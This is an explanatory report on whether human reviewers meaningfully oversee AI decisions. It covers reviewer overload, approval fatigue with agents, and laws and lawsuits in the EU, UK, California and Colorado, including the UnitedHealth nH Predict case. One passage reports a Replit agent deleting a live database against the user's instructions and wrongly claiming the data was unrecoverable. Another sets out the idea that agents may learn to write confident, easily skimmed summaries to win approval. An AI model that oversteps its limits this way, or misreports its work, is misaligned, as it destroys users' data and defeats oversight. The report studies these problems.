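The Norwegian trainees did better with AI and no worse afterwards, which seems to point the other way. But their AI only drew attention to a spot on the screen, and they still steered the camera, searched the bowel and judged what they saw. In the chest-pain example, the AI does the reasoning that the trainee is supposed to learn.

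People had similar fears about calculators in the 1960s, and schools adapted by continuing to teach basic arithmetic while shifting their emphasis to harder reasoning. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the comparison imperfect because AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, which calculators left to people.

Some lost skills also turn out not to matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can now handle many of those complications.

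That is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but it works less well for oversight. Chehade's younger colleagues can deal with a complication by another method, while a reviewer who can't judge a case without the AI has no other way to find its mistakes. The insurer tells patients that a doctor checks each decision, so it needs doctors who could have made those decisions themselves. If the AI has become so good that nobody needs the doctors' judgement, the insurer should say so and stop making that promise.

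The loss of skill may take years to show. The insurer's current reviewers learned to assess patients before the software arrived, and could probably recover the skill with practice. Their successors may never have assessed a patient without first seeing a predicted discharge date. They could look just as competent while the AI is right, and the people who could have taught them may have retired by the time it is wrong.

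### More files for the same reviewers

Even a doctor whose skills haven't declined needs time to check a decision properly. Suppose three doctors review an insurer's denials of care, and a proper review takes six minutes. Working eight hours without a break, they can review 240 denials a day. The insurer then uses AI to assess many more claims, and denials rise to 1,200 a day. Reviewing them all properly would take 15 doctors. If the insurer keeps only three, each must review 400 denials a day, at 72 seconds each. Patients suing insurers have alleged that actual reviews were far shorter than that.

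The doctors could check 240 files properly and leave 960 unread, or glance at all 1,200. Most people would probably skim them all and read closely only those that look odd. That makes sense when time is short, provided the mistakes are in the odd-looking files. But the file of the woman with the broken hip looks ordinary until someone reaches the nurse's note, so a skim could miss the mistake.

An insurer's review of denials can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. AI makes a denial less work to produce but not less work to check, while the written policy still requires a doctor to review every denial.

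At software companies, a colleague normally reviews a developer's change to a program before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company met the target in ten months.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
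| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that drew a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A good change may need no comment, but a silent approval doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

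Review seems to have become thinner because reviewers had too much to read, not because they trusted AI more. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as written by AI were about as likely as others to get a human reviewer and received slightly more comments.

Projects that publish their code show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations and found that the share of changes people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use than for other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor instead of counting each change equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes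 made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers' work presumably needs review the most.

### Twice the code, no more reversals

He and colleagues also report the best evidence that thinner review may do little harm. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, and across the company it fell slightly. AI-written changes also weren't followed by a disproportionate number of bug fixes in the next two weeks.

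If human review had been regularly catching serious faults, cutting it back this far should have quickly let some through. Perhaps much of the old review caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same faults. Either explanation would fit the earlier calculation that a reviewer who finds few errors adds little. An organisation that requires a person to read every change should have to explain what that person finds.

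Reversals, however, reflect only some of the problems in code. A change is reversed only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it with another. An unexploited security hole causes no reversal, and neither does working code that no one at the company understands, until someone has to change it.

The share can also stay flat while the number of problems grows. Per developer, reversals rose by about 1.4 times and bug fixes by about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

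This result is even weaker evidence for an insurer. Faulty code often crashes in front of people who know how to report it. In insurance, the nearest equivalent to a reversal is a denial overturned on appeal. An insurer could triple its denials, cut its review time to 72 seconds and see no increase in the share overturned if the people it wrongly denied didn't appeal.

### When the AI acts instead of advising

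When an AI only advises, a doctor judges one recommendation against one patient's file, and nothing happens until she signs. A person overseeing an AI agent gives approvals while the work is under way, and so sees it in fragments.

Suppose the insurer tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims. At its sixth step, the agent asks to merge two records that appear to belong to the same patient, and an employee approves. The records actually belong to two women with the same name. At the thirty-first step, the agent asks to send a letter ending one woman's care, "in line with her updated record". The request matches the merged record, so it looks correct. To catch the mistake, the employee would have to remember the merger from 25 steps earlier and suspect that it was wrong.

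Approving an agent's work step by step is also misleading when tasks are long. If each task takes 40 steps, and each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, about a third of tasks will contain at least one mistake. But a user who approves every request will be right 99% of the time, and so will learn to see reading the requests as wasted effort.

Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue: users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They trace it partly to the user's double role of wanting the task finished and having to monitor how the agent does it. Each careful check delays the result. The insurer's doctor has a similar conflict if her manager counts completed files, but an agent's user has it even without a manager.

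Reading more of an agent's output may not help much. An agent can generate plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can follow them, and Mitchell and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as why the agent changed course, can be impossible to answer in practice. People then rely on shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

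A high approval rate is a poor measure of how attentive people are, as it was for the Spanish police officers who used VioGén. A perfectly alert user of the 40-step agent would approve 99% of its requests, compared with 100% for a user who had stopped reading.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers' fatigue could affect the agents themselves. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work and train agents to win more of it, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even more careless. They propose this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

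Their position paper includes no experiment, and its summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", goes further than the colonoscopy evidence. They consider the objection that people will adapt to supervising agents, as people learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. Nobody has yet followed the same users for long enough to find out.

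An approval step can also fail when the reviewer isn't fatigued, because the agent may act without asking. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. By his account, he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database. Mitchell and colleagues cite the case as an example of agents deleting files without telling the user.

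The agent never asked Lemkin to approve the deletion. The approval requirement was only a sentence in his instructions, and the agent had enough access to delete the data without following it. A fixed limit, like the ceiling on an infusion pump, would have stopped the deletion. Replit later moved toward such a limit by separating its agent's development databases from live ones.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and it worked. A user who knew less about databases might have believed the agent.

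## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Some laws on AI decisions, including the European Union's main data protection law and Britain's version of it, apply only when no person is meaningfully involved. An organisation with a genuine reviewer falls outside these rules, which gives it a reason to appoint one and to exaggerate what that reviewer does. Other laws require human oversight regardless of how an organisation arranges its work. The EU's AI Act will require it for a list of high-risk uses, and California already does when health insurers deny care as medically unnecessary.

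### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that only calculates scores might think the article does not apply to it, because someone else makes the decisions.

The leading case on that argument is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.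 The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she went to court, and the German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU applied three conditions, all of which must hold. First, there must be a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed, since software produced the score. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the score played a "determining role" in whether people got credit, producing it was itself the decision.

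The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman might not be able to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain its reasoning, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have to, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it binds an organisation even if nobody complains. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive data.

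If the insurer that ended the care of the woman with the broken hip were in the EU and bought its discharge dates from a software company, the prediction could count as the decision, even though a doctor signs each letter. That would depend on how closely the insurer followed the dates. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, the contested point in SCHUFA was whether a score can be a decision at all, and the CJEU settled it using the German court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU didn't specify what percentage of the time lenders must follow a score for it to count as a decision. A score that banks follow 99% of the time plainly plays a determining role, but another agency could argue that its customers treat its score as one factor among several.

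It is hard to tell a careful loan officer from a careless one using a test based on how strongly the bank draws on the score. The acceptance rate of the Spanish police officers who used VioGén has the same weakness. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because when the test is met, the applicant gets an explanation and a way to object, and she may need both even if the officer was careful.

### Drivers who lost their accounts

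Uber shut several drivers out of its app after its software detected signs of fraud. When the drivers challenged this in court, Uber said that its own staff had made the decisions, unlike the company in SCHUFA, which said that someone else had. Uber told the court that employees in a specialist team had reviewed each case. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted this and found that the decisions weren't solely automated.

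In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and there was no sign that any of them had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

Uber held the evidence of what its reviewers did and failed to produce enough of it, so the appeal court did not need proof that they had rubber-stamped anything. For a deployer, this makes the records of a review nearly as important as the review itself. It also spares people who have lost their livelihood to an algorithm the impossible task of proving, from outside the company, that no reviewer thought about the decision.

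### Britain allows more and asks for safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. They move the law from a general ban with narrow exceptions to general permission with safeguards.

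Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Article 22B keeps restrictions on sensitive data, so a British insurer that used health records to end a patient's care automatically would still need explicit consent or a specific legal ground. For every significant automated decision, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation.

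What the law requires therefore depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, interprets the word in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO says a reviewer should look at the decision while it can still be changed, have the discretion and authority to change it, take the relevant data into account, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

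Several common arrangements fail this test. Spot checks do not count, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. Designing the system does not count, because the designer's work ended long before the decision about a particular person. Entering the data and leaving the rest to the software does not count either. A review that happens only after the decision has taken effect is too late.

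The ICO is more lenient in its example of an arrangement that passes. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the attendance data and issues a warning. The manager meets the legal test, having both authority and access to the data. But the data would not show that the clock was wrong or that the employee had agreed a later start with her supervisor, so the manager would probably miss that kind of mistake.

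The guidance is a draft, and the ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the regulator will withdraw the previous version once the new one is final. Until then, organisations have the ICO's provisional view of a new law that courts may interpret differently.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO also engaged with more than 30 employers about their use of automated recruitment tools, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Many said their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that the tools were often deciding who went forward, without meaningful human involvement. Keystone Law (2026) writes that employers don't realise they are making automated decisions or that they need safeguards. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human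 involvement inconsistently.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the findings refer to "many" of them without giving a percentage, so they can't show how common the problem is across Britain. But it is somewhat surprising to find it among employers confident enough to talk to their regulator. These employers may have sincerely believed that their staff were making the decisions. A recruiter who picks the winner from a shortlist feels that she made the decision, but she decided only among the people on the shortlist.

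### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, even when a person makes every final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, scoring people's credit, deciding on public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't include private insurers' decisions on individual claims, so the care-review system in the invented case might fall outside it.

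Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
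- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The second item is unusual because legislators seldom write a psychological finding into a statute. It is a fairly weak remedy, since a warning about AI errors helped only somewhat in the tissue-sample experiment. The Act requires providers to make awareness possible, but it doesn't limit how often overseers may accept wrong output or require anyone to measure how often they do.

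Article 14 requires people to confirm a result in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical trait, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, for most listed uses, tell people that it is using the system to help make decisions about them. Of the four things a reviewer needs, Article 26 covers competence and authority and Article 14 covers information, but neither mentions time. A regulator could treat time as part of "support", but an employer that gives a trained overseer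 400 files a day hasn't clearly broken the Act.

None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

South Korea and Vietnam have started sooner. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to arrange for people to manage and supervise "high-impact" AI, including AI used in hiring and loan screening. The government has promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and intervene in them.

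### California: doctors, privacy and dismissal

The United States has no general federal law on human review, and individual states have regulated the uses that concerned them. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician, or another licensed clinician competent in the relevant field, to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. AI may only assist. The clinician must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor. The insurer's software may not rely only on data about groups of other patients.

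This rule fits the woman with the broken hip better than any of the European ones. A discharge date predicted from how earlier patients fared would not be enough to deny her care, and a doctor who never opened her notes could hardly have considered her circumstances. The rule specifies who decides and what they must consider, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the review. It also might not protect her, because many Americans of her age belong to Medicare Advantage, a federal programme run through private insurers, whose plans are largely exempt from state rules under federal law. Federal rules for the programme also require an appropriate clinician to review such denials.

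A newer state law covers the clinicians who treat patients, not those who work for insurers. It protects their right to use their professional judgement when AI tools are part of patient care, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions resemble Article 22. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), but the regulations will not cover many systems because the state's privacy law applies only to certain businesses. For significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, a company must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. But the law firm ZwillGen notes that the regulations exclude any system whose outputs get meaningful human review, so a company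 that can show such review has none of these duties under the regulations. For the review to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's 2026 bill on dismissals, SB 947, into law on 30 September. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored SB 947 and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

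Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate its output, for example by reading the personnel file, looking at the employee's work or interviewing witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee gets a written notice that the system played the main part in the decision and that a person checked its output.

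Corroborating an output demands more than approving it, because the reviewer has to find a reason to believe it. In most of the experiments on reviewers, people accepted an answer unless they noticed something wrong with it. SB 947 reverses that default, at least on paper. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse scanner failed to record half of a worker's parcels, the software will rate her as slow, and a manager who checks the scanner's log will reach the same conclusion.

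The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They removed workers' right to sue for damages themselves and replaced a copy of the worker's last 12 months of data with a description of that data. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation and other remedies available in court. Once they show that an employer used a system to discipline someone, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. As in Amsterdam, this requires the party that has the records to produce them.

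SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, but the state's civil rights regulations on automated decisions already apply to employers that use software to choose among applicants. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), these regulations have applied since 1 October 2025. They prohibit discrimination regardless of who reviews the software's output.

### Colorado: review for those who ask

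Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which will start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an automated output "materially influences" a decision on a job, a home, a loan, insurance, healthcare, education or an essential public service. Rankings, scores and recommendations count if they are more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. Unlike California's privacy regulations, the law doesn't automatically exempt a company that has a human reviewer. ZwillGen thinks a company might still argue that a system has no material influence if a person reviews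 every output alongside the inputs and exercises independent judgement.

A company must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. They can then ask for meaningful human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the system's purpose, limitations and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

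That last condition comes closest of any rule here to prohibiting over-reliance. Over-reliance will be hard to prove from a single review, since a reviewer who agrees with the system may have been persuaded or may have simply deferred to it. It would be easier to prove from 500 reviews if all 500 upheld the system's output and the files showed that some outputs were plainly wrong.

The timing is less helpful. If the insurer ended a Colorado patient's care on day 17, its explanation could arrive on day 47, and she might not learn until then that she could ask for a review. The law also exempts tools that only summarise information for a person and produce no score or inference that sways the result. It would therefore not cover the doctor who relies on a one-page summary that omits the nurse's note, and neither do Anthropic's contractual rules.

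Colorado's attorney general must write detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. An interim draft appeared on 6 October 2026, followed by a public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft presumes material influence too readily and gives businesses too little time. The Chamber wants at least 12 months after the final rules. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, have asked for stronger rules. The details may change in the final version.

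### A recruiter who reads one application in five

Suppose a company advertises a job and gets 500 applications. Its software predicts how well each applicant would perform and ranks them. The recruiter carefully reads the top 100 applications, interviews eight people and hires one. She rejects the other 400 with one click, without opening them.

When the recruiter cut the list at 80%, she decided how many applicants to reject, but the software's ranking determined which ones. She might argue that setting the cutoff made the decision hers, since the ICO accepts that applying a rule set by a person needn't be an automated decision. The ICO's example is a shop that takes only certain payment cards. But that rule depends only on a card's known type, while the ranking evaluates each applicant. The hours she spent on the top 100 applicants are good evidence of human involvement in their cases,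 but not in the other 400.

All three SCHUFA conditions seem to hold for the 400. They have received a decision, no person looked at their applications, and the GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a significant effect. The company's best argument is the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. In 2018 guidance, European regulators accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications might need software to make a shortlist. But at five minutes each, 400 applications would take about 33 hours to read, or about a working week, so it would be hard to call human review impossible.

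In Britain she may reject them automatically, as long as the software used no sensitive data, but the company must offer the safeguards. If she read a random 20 of the 400, the company would still have to offer the safeguards, because nobody would have reviewed the other 380.

| Law | Does it cover the 400 rejections? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Have someone consider each application first, or fit an exception and offer human intervention and a way to contest |
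| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes | Tell applicants, hear their objections, offer human intervention and a way to contest |
| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027 | Assign a trained overseer with authority; tell applicants about the system |
| California privacy regulations | From 1 January 2027, if the state's privacy law covers the company | Give notice, explain on request, and offer an opt-out unless a hiring exception applies |
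| California SB 947 | No, because it covers only discipline and dismissal | Nothing |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it | Give notice, explain within 30 days, and offer human review on request where commercially reasonable |

The AI Act classifies the recruiter's software as high-risk, but it doesn't clearly forbid her from accepting the ranking with a single click. It requires that someone competent be able to override the ranking, and she could have done so. The GDPR, which is older and doesn't mention AI, is stricter on this point.

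Colorado's approach requires the least work from the company. If one in ten of the rejected applicants asked for a review, the recruiter would have 40 applications to read, which would take about three hours and twenty minutes. But the 360 who didn't ask wouldn't benefit, and someone who applied for a dozen jobs that week has little reason to ask for a review of one rejection.

### Do such rules make bad systems respectable?

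Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as noticing wrong advice and correcting for it. If so, a faulty algorithm is still unsafe with a reviewer, but it becomes easier to adopt because the agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, it is also easy to blame that person before the officials who bought the system and the company that sold it.

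The experiments on teachers, doctors and puzzle solvers support the first step of Green's argument, but not as fully as it requires, because reviewers did catch some errors. The second step, about legitimacy, is harder to test because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have abandoned if no law had let them add a reviewer. It is still plausible, since the British employers who called their tools "decision support" used a nominal human role to legitimize them, even if they believed in that role.

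The reply is that a legal duty gives people something to enforce. The Uber drivers could challenge their exclusion as solely automated because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions, and they won on appeal because Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had done much. The woman in the SCHUFA case established that a credit agency can't avoid the rules by leaving the last step to a bank. In both cases, people used the law to expose a human role that had little substance, rather than to legitimise it.

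The strength of this reply depends on who can bring a case. Under the GDPR, individuals can complain to a regulator and go to court. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out. Crenshaw quotes the state's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations," so the attorney general may never act against a company whose reviewers are merely rushed.

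Courts can also enforce only what the law requires. They can check whether a reviewer had training, authority and access to the file, but a company with excellent records could prove all three even if its reviewers caught only 5% of the errors. None of these laws sets a share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so Green's criticism still holds on this point despite the reply.

Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under the same rule, the insurer would have to test, before sending the first letter, whether its doctors catch wrong discharge dates. That is reasonable to ask of a large insurer or a national benefits agency, but a small town's housing office may not be able to afford such a test, and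 might give up a system that would have made fewer mistakes than its staff.

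## When are organisations sued for letting AI decide?

In the best-known American lawsuits over AI decisions, people who lost care or work have sued under older rules on contracts, discrimination and credit reports. They haven't relied on laws about human review, because many of those laws are too new and some leave enforcement to public officials.

Nearly all of these cases are unfinished. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit has decided only that the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened. The one prominent case that has ended with a finding that the conduct did happen is a small Canadian one about an airline's chatbot.

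### A promise that doctors decide

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth Group, its insurance company and its subsidiary naviHealth in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*.

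The case is about nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates how much care she will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors and told employees to follow it or be fired. They also allege that the company knew it was inaccurate, because patients who appealed against a denial won more than 90% of the time. The plaintiffs have not yet had to prove these claims.

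The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, though people often quote it as the software's error rate. According to Potter, the plaintiffs say about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than most. High reversal rates are also normal in Medicare Advantage plans like Lokken's. Potter, a critic of the industry, cites 2023 figures showing that more than 80% of appealed denials across all such plans were overturned. The 90% is a bad sign about how UnitedHealth denied care, but it is weak evidence that software was the reason.

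In its plan documents, UnitedHealth told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". That sentence became central to the lawsuit, largely because most of the other claims failed. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act displaces state laws on the same subject. Deciding whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict would have required him to judge matters that federal rules already govern. The contract claim survived because he only needs to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it wrote. A claim that UnitedHealth breached the duty of good faith implied in every such contract also survived.

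None of the patients had finished Medicare's four-level appeals process, so Tunheim also had to excuse them from doing so. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the last level, so nobody ever received a final decision they could challenge in court. Assuming this was true, he held that more appeals would be futile.

The surviving claim is narrow because it concerns only whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would make coverage decisions, regardless of whether those decisions were medically right. An insurer could avoid such a claim in future by mentioning software in its plan documents. That change would leave patients no better off, although federal rules would still require a clinician to review denials.

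### UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict

Tunheim recorded in 2025 that UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group described how its staff use the program but maintained that they never use it to deny care. The program estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain there, how much therapy they will get, and what help they will need afterwards. UnitedHealth calls it a support tool for planning.

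According to UnitedHealth, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care. A coordinator who can't tell whether care is medically necessary passes the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are all physicians. Only the medical directors can deny care, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

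nH Predict can influence a denial even if no medical director sees its output. Having the most qualified people handle the refusals is sensible on paper, but UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use the software to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care, though the coordinators have the final say on the schedule. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, and nH Predict forecasts a stay of 17 days for one and 30 for the other. If the coordinator follows the forecasts, the first patient faces a possible denial 13 days before the second, even if the doctor who reviews both files judges them independently.

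That kind of influence may not breach the contract, because a doctor would still be making the decision. The plaintiffs' case is stronger if staff were pressured to match the forecasts. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages across many patients. If coordinators worked under such a target, they had a reason to write up each case to fit the forecast, and the doctor then decided from their write-up. The forecast could therefore have largely determined when care ended, even if only doctors denied care.

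### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

Before a trial, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery mostly to whether nH Predict had replaced its doctors. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed considerably broader discovery in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
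|---|---|---|
| Design | How nH Predict works, its aims and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors, and who they were | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital, and records of buying naviHealth to handle such claims | General figures for value, revenue and profit |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, back to November 2017 | Discipline records of naviHealth's other employees |
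| Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Government investigations | Records of those into AI or nH Predict in claims for care after hospital | Records of unrelated investigations |

The plaintiffs can't see the algorithm's code, but their contract claim depends less on the code than on how doctors use it. Two insurers could run identical code even if doctors at one felt free to ignore its forecasts and doctors at the other lost their bonus for doing so. Staff records would show this difference. The code would matter more if the court had to decide whether the forecasts were accurate, or fair to patients with rare conditions, and the contract claim doesn't raise either question.

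Elkins also ordered records from 2017 onwards. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict only in July 2019, but a change in practice at that point could be circumstantial evidence. She cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing is suggestive, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the rise can't show what the software did by itself.

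Old records are a burden as well as a risk. UnitedHealth got an extra month to hand over records after its lawyers described how hard it was to collect files going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The company must also identify the staff who took part in denying care to 300 potential class members, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

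### One lawsuit for thousands of patients

The plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which requires the court to certify a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to request certification and UnitedHealth until 4 March 2027 to oppose the request. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

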